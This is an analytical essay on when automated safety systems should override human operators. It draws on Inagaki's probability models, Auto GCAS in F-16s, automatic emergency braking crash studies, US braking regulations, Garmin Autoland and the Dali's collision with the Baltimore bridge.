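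A committee of the US National Research Council was more cautious about air traffic control. It concluded that machines could gather and analyze information, but that controllers should make the decisions, with a few exceptions. This does not necessarily contradict Inagaki, because controllers often have minutes to decide.

### Actions the operator has approved in advance

Some aircraft already make corrections automatically during takeoff. *Challenge toward ultimate safety* (Inagaki, 2002) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has two very large engines. If one fails on the runway, the other swings the aircraft sideways with more force than a pilot can easily correct. When the difference in thrust between the engines exceeds about 10 percent of the rated thrust, a computer moves the rudder to compensate, but the pilots still decide whether to stop the takeoff.

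*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) would extend this to a case where the crew reacted correctly but missed a step. In 1995, a Boeing 757 was descending toward Cali, Colombia, at night with its speed brakes (wing panels that add drag) extended. When the ground proximity system warned of terrain, the pilot immediately pulled up and applied full thrust, but he left the speed brakes out, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

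Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the speed brakes could have prevented the crash. He can hardly imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at the same time, so the computer would be carrying out the pilot's latest intention. He proposes letting a machine act without an order in an emergency if the operator has approved that kind of action beforehand. The automatic system that pulls combat aircraft up before they hit the ground works similarly.

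Operators can approve an automatic action in advance, which partly answers the objection that the machine usurps their authority. Advance approval works best for actions that are almost never wrong under the stated conditions, such as retracting speed brakes. It works less well for automatic aborts, because a pilot who approves them in a classroom knows much less about the takeoff in which one will happen.

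### Warning a driver or braking

Suppose a car's sensors detect an obstacle at night and it sounds an alert, but the driver sees nothing and suspects a false alarm. The car can do nothing more, or it can brake by itself. Inagaki and Sheridan calculated how often each choice would prevent an accident.

In one model, the computer first judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe, for example because the car ahead is braking hard. If the situation seems unsafe, the computer checks whether the driver is already braking, and it intervenes only if the driver seems to be doing nothing.

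Let U mean that the situation really is unsafe, and S that it is safe. Let A mean that the driver is taking action, and NA that the driver is not. Quotation marks show what the computer has concluded, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges an unsafe situation to be unsafe. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two judgments fail independently. When the driver is doing nothing about a real danger, the probability that a warning prevents the accident is

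P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver responds).

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so the last factor disappears:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

If the computer recognizes 95 percent of dangers and 98 percent of inactive drivers, and 60 percent of drivers respond to a warning in time, the warning prevents 56 percent of the accidents (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.6). Automatic braking prevents 93 percent because it doesn't depend on the driver's response.

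The computer can also intervene when it shouldn't, in two ways:

- The driver is already braking, but the computer misses it. The probability is P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A), which is very small because a car can easily detect whether someone is pressing the brake pedal.
- The traffic is safe, but the computer judges it unsafe. The probability is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). If the computer misjudges one safe situation in 1,000, this comes to just under 0.1 percent.

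These probabilities are the same whether the car warns or brakes, but the consequences are different. A false warning annoys the driver and may teach them to ignore the next one, while false braking can cause a rear-end collision.

### How the balance shifts with time

The equations show how often each kind of support works, but deciding which is better also requires comparing the losses from accidents and false interventions. Let r be the probability that the danger is real when the computer intervenes, and h the probability that a warned operator responds in time. Let M be the loss from an accident and F the extra loss from a false action compared with a false warning.

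Acting prevents the accidents that a warned operator would have failed to avoid, which is worth r(1 − h)M. It costs an extra (1 − r)F in false interventions. Acting is therefore better than warning when

r > F / (F + (1 − h)M).

This is the threshold for acting derived earlier, with the loss from an accident scaled down to the share that a warning would not prevent. For the operators in the previous section who typically respond in 5 seconds, with M at 100 and F at 5, the threshold changes with the time available as follows:

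| Time available | Operators who respond in time | Machine should act if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99.5% | 91% |
| 10 seconds | 84% | 24% |
| 2 seconds | 9% | 5% |

With 30 seconds left, the machine should act only if it is nearly certain of the danger, and otherwise just warn. With 2 seconds left, it should act on weak evidence, because a warning would do almost nothing. Inagaki's position follows from this table without assuming that machines judge better than people. The machine in the example is equally accurate in all three rows.

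The table leaves out the effect described earlier, that the threshold rises again when late action prevents less harm.

### Blocking a lane change

The lane change described earlier is the harder case, because the car has to stop its driver from moving into the path of a faster car. The computer judges in the opposite order, first whether the driver intends to change lanes and then whether the lane is safe.

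Inagaki and Sheridan compare three responses: a warning, soft protection (a stiffer steering wheel) and hard protection (temporarily ignoring the driver's steering). All three depend on the computer detecting both the lane change and the danger, which has probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|U). The warning and soft protection also depend on whether the driver gives up the lane change.

Suppose the computer detects 90 percent of intended lane changes and 95 percent of dangers, and that 60 percent of drivers give up after a warning and 80 percent when the wheel stiffens. (These figures too are illustrative.)

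| Response | Accidents prevented | If the lane was in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 51% | The driver is annoyed |
| Soft protection | 68% | The driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | 86% | The driver cannot change lanes |

As with braking, the probability of a false intervention, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), is the same for all three responses and is difficult to reduce. Inagaki and Sheridan note that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and that no single limit suits every driver. The computer may classify a gap as dangerous when a confident driver thinks it ample.

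The computer is also more likely to misread the driver than in the braking case. To intervene in time, it has to infer the intention to change lanes from signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and some drivers will look in the mirror without intending to change lanes.

A mistake of that kind matters less if the car stiffens the wheel than if it sounds a warning, because a driver who isn't turning the wheel won't feel it stiffen but will hear the warning. This is true only if the car intervenes silently, and a driver who doesn't know that the wheel has stiffened may be startled when trying to turn it a moment later.

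### What drivers accept

Inagaki and two colleagues compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator, for both braking and lane changes. Warnings failed to prevent accidents when drivers disregarded them, and automatic action did better in both cases. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning.

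Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want. They recommend letting the driver take authority back, as soft protection does, and think this might also help with false automatic braking. The drawback in the lane-change example is the gap between 86 and 68 percent, since some of the drivers who override it will be wrong.

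The simulated computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so the drivers never felt the car brake for nothing. They may stop accepting automatic braking after a few false stops on a real road. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, who studied people's ratings of trust in such systems, also warn in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999) that people may not accept traded authority even where safety requires it.

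### Objections to the model

Inagaki and Sheridan assign no values to their probabilities, but their equations prove that action prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, whatever the values. The equations for a warning include the driver's chance of responding as an extra factor, which cannot raise the result. This does not prove that action is better overall. If 95 percent of drivers respond to a warning, the threshold in the example above is 50 percent, and a system with many false alarms should only warn.

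A more serious difficulty is that the computer can detect that a driver isn't braking, but not why. The driver may be looking at a phone, or may have seen that the car ahead is turning off the road and be planning to steer around it. Wally Schirra was right to do nothing on top of his rocket. A machine that treats inaction as a sign of incapacity will sometimes overrule a person who knows more.

Designers have two main ways to decide when a machine should take over. In the first, which Inagaki calls a critical-event strategy, the machine takes over when a defined event occurs, such as an obstacle coming within a certain distance. This is simple to build but takes little account of the operator's condition. The second measures the operator's workload or performance, for instance by heart rate, pupil size or steering. The measurements have to suit each individual, some people dislike being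 monitored, and a drop in performance may show up only after the operator needed help.

Even a simple event can be hard to define. Spoilers are panels that rise from an airliner's wings after landing to press the wheels onto the runway, and most airliners deploy them automatically. Inagaki describes how engineers have repeatedly revised the definition of "landed." The Boeing 737 originally counted as landed when its wheels were spinning fast enough, but wheels can slide on a wet runway without spinning up. In 1993, an Airbus A320 touched down at Warsaw in bad weather with one main landing gear leg not firmly on the ground. The spoilers stayed down for about nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

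Airbus's remedy handles doubtful information unusually well. If only one landing gear leg is compressed, the spoilers now rise by 10 degrees instead of the full 50. If the aircraft is landing, this brings the other leg down and the spoilers then deploy fully. The partial deployment does little harm if the computer is wrong, and it produces the evidence needed for full deployment if the computer is right.

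### Surprises when control changes hands

People who do not know that a machine has taken control may act against it. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the landing. He knew that the mode was on but did not cancel it correctly, and tried to push the aircraft down by hand while the autopilot was set to climb. Inagaki explains that the autopilot treated the pilot's force as a disturbance and applied more control to counter it. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

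Trading control would in principle prevent the human and the machine from fighting over it, because only one of them has control at a time. This works only if both have correct information about which one that is, so Inagaki and his colleagues added level 6.5, at which the machine announces an action as it takes it, to the scale of automation.

Returning control to a person is riskier than taking it away. Inagaki describes a car with lane-keeping assistance that detects that the driver has stopped steering. The car could announce that it will switch the assistance off in 10 seconds unless the driver becomes more active. A drowsy driver may not hear this, and the car would then go straight on at the next curve. An operator's failure to respond is therefore a reason for the machine to take or keep control.

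Frequent switches between manual and automatic control are disruptive too. In a laboratory tracking task that switched every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles hurt performance. This matters little for an emergency brake that acts once in several years, but much more for a system that adjusts to the operator's workload from minute to minute.

People may also come to depend on the machine. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) reports an experiment in which twenty students used a simulated cruise control that could not brake hard. For seven trials in a row, an alert sounded whenever the car ahead braked too sharply for the system. On the next trial the alert failed, and the students were significantly slower to brake. Inagaki also recounts that concern about such dependence led Japanese regulators to permit early automatic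 braking systems that reduced the damage in a collision but did not try to avoid it.

He doubts that the concern applies to emergency braking. Drivers rarely see it work, so they have little experience on which to build trust, and it acts for only a few seconds, too briefly for them to gain anything by leaving the task to the car. This is persuasive about those few seconds, but it does not cover drivers who look at their phones throughout a journey because they know the car can brake.

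### Recent work on when to switch

A simulator study measured part of the trade-off. Participants who were not pilots worked with an autopilot on a maritime surveillance mission in which enemy ships could damage the aircraft. One version of the autopilot followed waypoints and left the person to steer clear of the ships. The other avoided the ships automatically, which led to less damage and more predictable results but longer missions.

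*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) reports that an autopilot that avoided ships protected the aircraft better than a waypoint autopilot, but participants understood the situation less well when using it. When the workload was high, 44.4 percent answered a question about the situation correctly with the ship-avoiding autopilot, compared with 70.3 percent with the waypoint autopilot. Participants were therefore less prepared to take over if the ship-avoiding autopilot failed. The paper recommends an autopilot that adapts to keep the person engaged.

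Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, replace rules of thumb about switching control with a calculation. At each step, they compare the expected future loss if the person has control with the expected loss if the machine does, and add a penalty for switching. They also account for the possibility that the person fails to override the machine when they should.

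In a simplified version, suppose the machine has control, and let Δ be the benefit of the person having it instead. An override takes effort and attention h from the person and happens with probability p, so its expected gain is pΔ − h. If the machine asks for a handover and the person agrees, the change is certain but adds a further burden a, so the gain is Δ − h − a.

With h = 2 and a = 3, an override is worthwhile for an alert operator (p = 0.5) once Δ passes 4, but for an inattentive operator (p = 0.1) only once Δ passes 20. A handover is worthwhile once Δ passes 5, so a machine working with an inattentive operator should request one long before an override becomes worthwhile.

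In a test with a small drone that had to hold its altitude, their method performed better than leaving either the person or the machine permanently in control. The result supports Inagaki's argument about constraints only weakly, because a method that is free to switch can also choose never to switch. The test did not measure how real operators behave, and the researchers leave measuring p on them to future work. They propose estimating p from the interventions that the machine observes, which would be difficult for an emergency system whose operators may face one real emergency in a career.

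Their model is also less favorable to machine authority than Inagaki's in one important respect. The person can take control unilaterally, but the machine can take control only if the person agrees. This suits a tired drone operator who is glad to hand over, but it doesn't help a distracted driver who is two seconds from a collision and in no position to agree.

The law has not settled who is responsible for those two seconds either. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports a talk in which Pritchett described a gap between authority and responsibility in current US aviation rules. She also argued that designing a person and a machine to depend on each other is harder than designing each to work alone. Handing authority to the machine in the last seconds needs that harder kind of design, because the machine has to be ready to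 take over a task the person has been doing.

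## Do machines do better than people in the seconds available?

Inagaki's case for trading authority depends on machines acting better than people when only a second or two remains. Fighter aircraft that pull themselves out of dives and cars that brake by themselves are stronger evidence for this than his simulator trials, because both have now acted many times in real danger.

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

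Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they faint in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up, or fix their attention on a target. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such F-16 losses in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, in which 24 people died. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

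Engineers added six warning systems to the F-16, according to Air Force Magazine, but the accident rate per flying hour did not change. Warnings could not help unconscious pilots, and conscious pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned too early. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the deaths in fighter and attack aircraft in 2003 and found that most occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or could not react at all.

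The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the combat aircraft system mentioned earlier that takes control when the pilot does not respond. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe its cycle, which repeats throughout the flight:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
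2. It projects the aircraft's path forward.
3. It draws a profile of the ground ahead.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If the two meet, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then hands control back.

The projected path includes the recovery itself, so the computer is continually checking whether a pull-up begun now would still clear the ground. Earlier systems used height, which is a poor guide. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 450 knots needs about 1,300 feet to pull out at 5 g, while one descending at 10 degrees at the same speed needs only about 70 feet. A warning set at 1,300 feet would sound in every shallow, harmless descent, and one set at 70 feet would come far too late in the steep dive. (These are rough figures that assume constant speed and wings already level.)

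### Why it waits

To find out how early an automatic recovery can begin, test pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Niedober and colleagues report that a recovery bothers pilots if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment. That margin also has to cover every error in the map, the navigation and the predicted pull-up. Air Force Magazine reports that in service the system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare.

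Waiting this long does little harm, because a pull-up that just clears the ground saves the pilot as surely as an earlier one. It also improves the evidence, because a pilot on a bombing run who intends to pull up will normally have done so by then. The dive is therefore much more likely to be a mistake in the last half second than five seconds earlier. A warning that late would be of little use, because only about one in 250 of the operators in the earlier example, who typically respond in 5 seconds, would respond within 0.8 seconds.

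The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, so it must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not impede the pilot, who needs to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. A reactor designer would rank these differently, but a reactor crew doesn't deliberately approach the limits several times a day. If Auto GCAS interrupted attacks, pilots would switch it off, and it would prevent no collisions.

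The machine acts without the pilot's consent, but Fabara notes that the pilot can end the recovery at any time. Pilots seem comfortable with this arrangement. When Niedober and colleagues asked for the highest level of automation people would accept in Auto GCAS, 65 percent of test pilots and 80 percent of 15 engineers chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person.

### What counts as a save

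In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. That record is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560 pull-ups. The F-16 fleet began receiving the system in September 2014.

JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Tal Galor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, credited the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system in December 2026 with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Before the system entered service, Fabara reported a forecast that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life. It has already exceeded the forecast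 for lives.

Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. In one case there is little doubt. A student fainted in a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him to recover. Shapiro estimates he was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft automatically rolled upright and climbed. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the pull-up and contributed to it.

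The first save is harder to judge. That pilot was conscious and pulled 7 g himself. He leveled off 1,680 feet above the ground, roughly 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery alone would have managed, according to Air Force Magazine. (The same article also gives a recovery height of just over 500 feet for this save, which does not match.) Without the automatic system's head start, he might have pulled up a fraction of a second too late, or he might have been about to pull up anyway, and no recording can show which.

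The total number of saves is still plausible, because 12 in 12 years is one a year, fewer than the 2.6 F-16 ground collisions a year that the Air Force averaged from 1992 to 2004. Even if half of those pilots would have recovered unaided, the system saved six aircraft that warnings had failed to protect. Comparing collisions per flying hour in F-16s with and without the system would be a stronger test, since it would also count the crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths is a projection that has not been tested this way.

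Several military services have judged Auto GCAS worth buying. Lockheed Martin began fitting it to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is adding it to two more types of aircraft. Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Lawmakers there pressed for it after a pilot disappeared off the east coast in January 2026. The Taiwanese air force says a computer failure may have caused that crash, in which case collision avoidance software might not have prevented it.

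### The same idea in a light aircraft

Small propeller aircraft can also fly into hillsides, so the FAA paid for tests of a version that NASA had adapted for light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, simulated more than 60,000 situations with a model of a Cessna 172. The system acted in 49,804 of them and kept the aircraft off the ground in 98.45 percent of those, which leaves about 770 crashes. It did slightly worse with climbing left turns (96.6 percent) than with climbing right turns (98.8 percent).

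They then ran the software on recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, none of which had ended in a collision. The system would have taken control at least once on over 30 percent of them. The tracks cover about 3,000 hours, so there would have been roughly one flight with a needless intervention for every hour and a quarter of flying. Most of these interventions would have happened near airports, where aircraft are supposed to approach the ground. Practice landings and training for emergency landings both set the system off.

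Under the F-16's ranking of requirements, this version fails the second but does well on the third. Hook and colleagues suggest giving up some protection to reduce the nuisance. The F-16's system does both well, but that aircraft has precise navigation, a great deal of power and a computer that already flies it. A Cessna has much less power to climb away from rising ground, so its system has to act earlier, when the evidence is weaker.

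### Emergency braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has acted far more often than Auto GCAS, so researchers can estimate its benefit without judging each case. The largest study comes from PARTS, a partnership in which automakers and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) links equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states.

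Nobody knows exactly how much, or where, each car was driven, so PARTS compares two roles in the same kind of crash. AEB should reduce how often a car hits the one ahead, but not how often another car hits it from behind, so the second number indicates how much the car was exposed to traffic. Suppose cars without AEB hit the car ahead 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, and cars with AEB did so 500 times for every 1,000. AEB would then have halved the crashes it is meant to prevent. A statistical model adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

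| Type of crash | Reduction | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Hitting the car ahead, moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Hitting the car ahead, serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

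The systems are also improving. The reduction in all crashes with the car ahead rose from 45.5 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021–2023. CollisionWeek's *GM UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that General Motors and the University of Michigan found a similar result for GM's vehicles, with 57 percent fewer injury crashes. Automakers were involved in both studies, but the crash data came from police reports, not from the automakers.

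PARTS measures exposure by how often cars are struck from behind, which assumes that AEB does not change that rate. This assumption is more doubtful than the others. If AEB makes cars brake harder or brake unnecessarily, other drivers will hit them from behind more often, and those extra crashes would make AEB look more effective than it is. For example, if AEB raised the number of times a car was struck by 5 percent, a true reduction of 46.6 percent would appear as 49.1 percent. PARTS defends the assumption by citing comparisons that used actual mileage, and even a much larger error would leave most of the benefit intact.

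The PARTS estimate also includes the effect of forward collision warnings, because every car with AEB in the data had them too. It compared cars with both systems to cars with neither. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimated the effects separately. Warning alone reduced crashes with the car ahead by 27 percent, and warning with automatic braking reduced them by 50 percent. Braking therefore prevented another 23 of every 100 crashes expected with neither system. These field results support Inagaki and Sheridan's braking equations, in which action prevents at least as many accidents as a warning.

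The PARTS results for lane keeping are similar but less clear. Cars that only warned the driver about drifting out of the lane had 2 percent fewer crashes in which they ran off the road, a difference that could be due to chance. Cars that also steered back had 5.3 percent fewer. The two confidence intervals overlap, and drivers switch off lane systems more often than AEB.

### Pedestrians, darkness and braking for nothing

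AEB is far less effective for people on foot. A pedestrian is smaller than a car, may step out from behind something, and can change direction suddenly, so the computer has less time and weaker evidence. Cicchino found in 2022 that pedestrian detection reduced crashes with pedestrians by about 27 percent, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night or where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. The system would be most valuable in the dark, when drivers also see worst and about three quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen.

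PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looks for other weak spots by asking where cars with AEB make up an unusually large share of the crashes AEB should prevent. Among 495,253 crashes with a car ahead, cars with AEB were overrepresented in those involving older drivers, curves or wintry roads. Among crashes with people outside a vehicle, they were overrepresented when the victim was aged 15 to 19. Neither a driver nor AEB can stop a car quickly on ice, and a forward-facing radar or camera may lose track of the car in front on a bend. PARTS doesn't treat these patterns as a direct measure of effectiveness, because it could not tell whether a system was switched on or working when the crash happened.

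Evidence on false braking is much poorer because it consists mostly of complaints. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have described automatic brakes reacting to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a curve. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation is still open. The complaints could come from a very rare defect or from a common one that few drivers report, and nobody can tell which without knowing how far the trucks had traveled.

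### The American rule

The US government decided in 2024 to require automatic emergency braking (AEB), but judged that existing systems were not good enough. The standard NHTSA issued that May applies to new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. When a collision is imminent, the brakes must also engage at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

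NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year, less than 1 percent of American road deaths. The figure is small partly because most new cars already have some form of AEB, so it counts only the gain from better systems. Automakers objected that the rule would raise prices and frustrate drivers, and their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025. The court has put the case on hold. In an amendment described in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but rejected the industry's other requests.

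On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), and safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* quotes NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison: "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." The proposal also sets out how to check that a car detects a fault in its own AEB and tells the driver. Some trade publications reported the extension as final, but the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

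### How long people take

Drivers who are paying attention brake quickly. In a widely cited review from 2000, the psychologist Marc Green put the typical time to reach the brake pedal at about 0.7 seconds when the driver expects to brake, 1.25 seconds for an ordinary surprise such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds when something unexpected enters the road.

Drivers who have let the car drive take longer to respond. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of 2.7 seconds between the car's request to take over and the driver's first response. The averages of individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. At 65 mph, a car covers about 260 feet in 2.7 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or tablet were slower, and drivers in more urgent situations were faster.

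Most of these studies took place in simulators, with participants who knew that a request to take over would come. They also measured how soon drivers first touched the wheel or pedals, which is not the same as driving well. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. Two seconds in an emergency is therefore too little time, even for a driver who responds to the request at once, unless the right response is as simple as braking.

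Airline pilots do better because they train for a specific emergency, but they still make mistakes. In most of the overruns behind Inagaki's takeoff model, the crew began stopping too late. According to the FAA's takeoff safety training material, about three quarters of rejected takeoffs begin at 80 knots or less, where stopping is easy, and only about 2 percent begin above 120 knots. If one rejection in 1,000 ends in an overrun and all the overruns come from that 2 percent, about one in 20 rejections above 120 knots ends in an overrun. Only about a quarter of the overruns involved any loss of engine thrust. In the rest, the crew abandoned the takeoff for another reason, often a tire problem, while the engines still had enough power to continue.

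These figures show that people make the decision badly under pressure, but they leave out every crew that correctly carried on and had nothing to report. They also can't show that a computer would do better, since no airliner has a computer that makes the decision. The case for using one still rests on Inagaki's model and his simulator.

### An aircraft that landed itself

Some light aircraft can now land without a pilot. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, is for a passenger whose pilot has collapsed. When someone presses a button, or the system detects that the pilot is incapacitated, Autoland picks an airport, broadcasts its planned landing by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot can switch it off and fly by hand.

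Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. At high altitude, lack of oxygen can incapacitate pilots in less than a minute without their noticing, so the system takes over when cabin pressure falls too far. Both pilots had put on their oxygen masks and were able to fly, but they left Autoland engaged and monitored it. The operator explained that they were dealing with icing, cloud and mountains at the time. The plane landed safely near Denver. In a brief summary of the case, the Royal Australian Air Force concludes that trusted automation can preserve room for people to decide.

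One landing can't show how reliable the system is, and two healthy pilots would very probably have landed too. The case is more useful as evidence of what crews will accept. The system took control without the pilots' consent because the cabin pressure indicated that they might be unconscious. They were conscious, but the system radioed air traffic control that they were incapacitated. The pilots could have taken back control at any time and chose to leave the system on. They had minutes to decide, unlike a fighter pilot half a second from the last safe moment to act.

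### Whether automation dulls the people it backs up

A machine could do better than a person in the last second and still make the whole journey less safe, if people pay less attention because of it. In Inagaki's experiment, twenty students braked late when an expected alert did not sound. This supports the worry, though he doubts that it applies to emergency braking.

The worry that automation makes people less attentive is better founded when the automation works all the time. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who together drove a Tesla more than 12,000 miles with partial automation, which steers and keeps the car's distance while the driver supervises. They set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention, and over time they learned how quickly they had to respond to keep the warnings from escalating. It is less clear that the warnings made them watch the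 road any better.

Skills can fade as well. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign clinics or patients at random, so something else may have changed too. If the AI caused the drop, a few months of using it weakened a skill the doctors had practiced for years.

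Systems that rarely act seem to avoid most of this. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), based on interviews with F-16 pilots in the system's first year, describes trust that was mostly appropriate, with a healthy skepticism. The interviews gave one hint of changed behavior. The display shows two sets of chevrons converging as an automatic recovery approaches, and a pilot could use them to judge how low it is safe to go. The pilot would then be using a safety system to fly closer to the ground, which its designers did not intend.

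For AEB, the crash records already include some of the effect of driver carelessness. If carelessness made drivers of equipped cars hit the car ahead more often, those crashes would have lowered PARTS's 49 percent figure, which still shows a large net benefit. The figure does not cover other crashes that carelessness might cause, such as drifting off the road.

### Where the comparison is settled

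Machines do better than people at pulling up a fighter whose pilot has not responded by the last half second, and at braking for a vehicle ahead at ordinary speeds. In both tasks the danger is easy to define, the system can detect it well with a map or radar, and one simple action is nearly always right. The evidence for braking is stronger because it comes from hundreds of thousands of crashes and does not depend on judging what a particular driver would have done.

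The comparison is still open for pedestrians on dark roads and for light aircraft near the ground, where the machine reacts fast enough but cannot yet reliably tell danger from safety. It is also open for takeoffs, because nobody has tested a machine in service. When people have minutes and know something the sensors don't detect, as Wally Schirra did on his rocket, the machine's speed gives it no advantage.

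Even in the settled cases, Auto GCAS and AEB, the systems mostly help people who are doing nothing about the danger, or too little. Their records don't show whether a machine does better than a person who has seen the danger and is deliberately doing something different, which is when the question of final authority matters most.

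## Is stopping safe?

A fighter jet that pulls up needlessly loses a few seconds, and a car that brakes for a shadow usually loses little more. The case for shutting down when in doubt assumes that a full stop does just as little harm, because a stopped machine is safe. This is mostly true of refineries and reactors, but much less true of a ship in a channel, a power grid or a human heart.

### The Dali

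Early on March 26, 2024, the containership Dali was leaving Baltimore at 8.9 knots when a signal wire came loose in its main switchboard. A label wrapped around the end of the wire had kept it from going fully into its terminal. The loose wire caused a breaker to open, and the ship's low-voltage network lost power. The lights went out, the three pumps that move the rudder stopped, and so did the pumps that circulate cooling water through the main engine. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) gives the sequence:

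| Seconds after the first blackout | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Low-voltage power fails, with the bow about 3,200 feet from the bridge |
| 8 | Main engine trips on low cooling-water pressure |
| 58 | Electrician restores low-voltage power, and the rudder works again |
| 70 | Emergency generator connects, 25 seconds later than the rules allow |
| 122 | Pilot orders the crew to drop an anchor |
| 124 | Second blackout begins, because a fuel pump for the generators did not restart after the first |
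| 156 | Low-voltage power returns, but the engine needs a manual restart |
| 249 | Bow hits a bridge pier at 6.4 knots |

The main span of the Francis Scott Key Bridge fell within seconds, killing six highway workers. The NTSB puts the cost of replacing the bridge at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

The engine's safety system tripped at second 8 because of a real loss of cooling-water pressure, as its builder intended. The trip protected the engine but left a ship of 112,000 metric tons without propulsion as it headed for a bridge. A ship's rudder works best when the propeller drives water past it, so the crew could not steer effectively even after the rudder pumps came back on.

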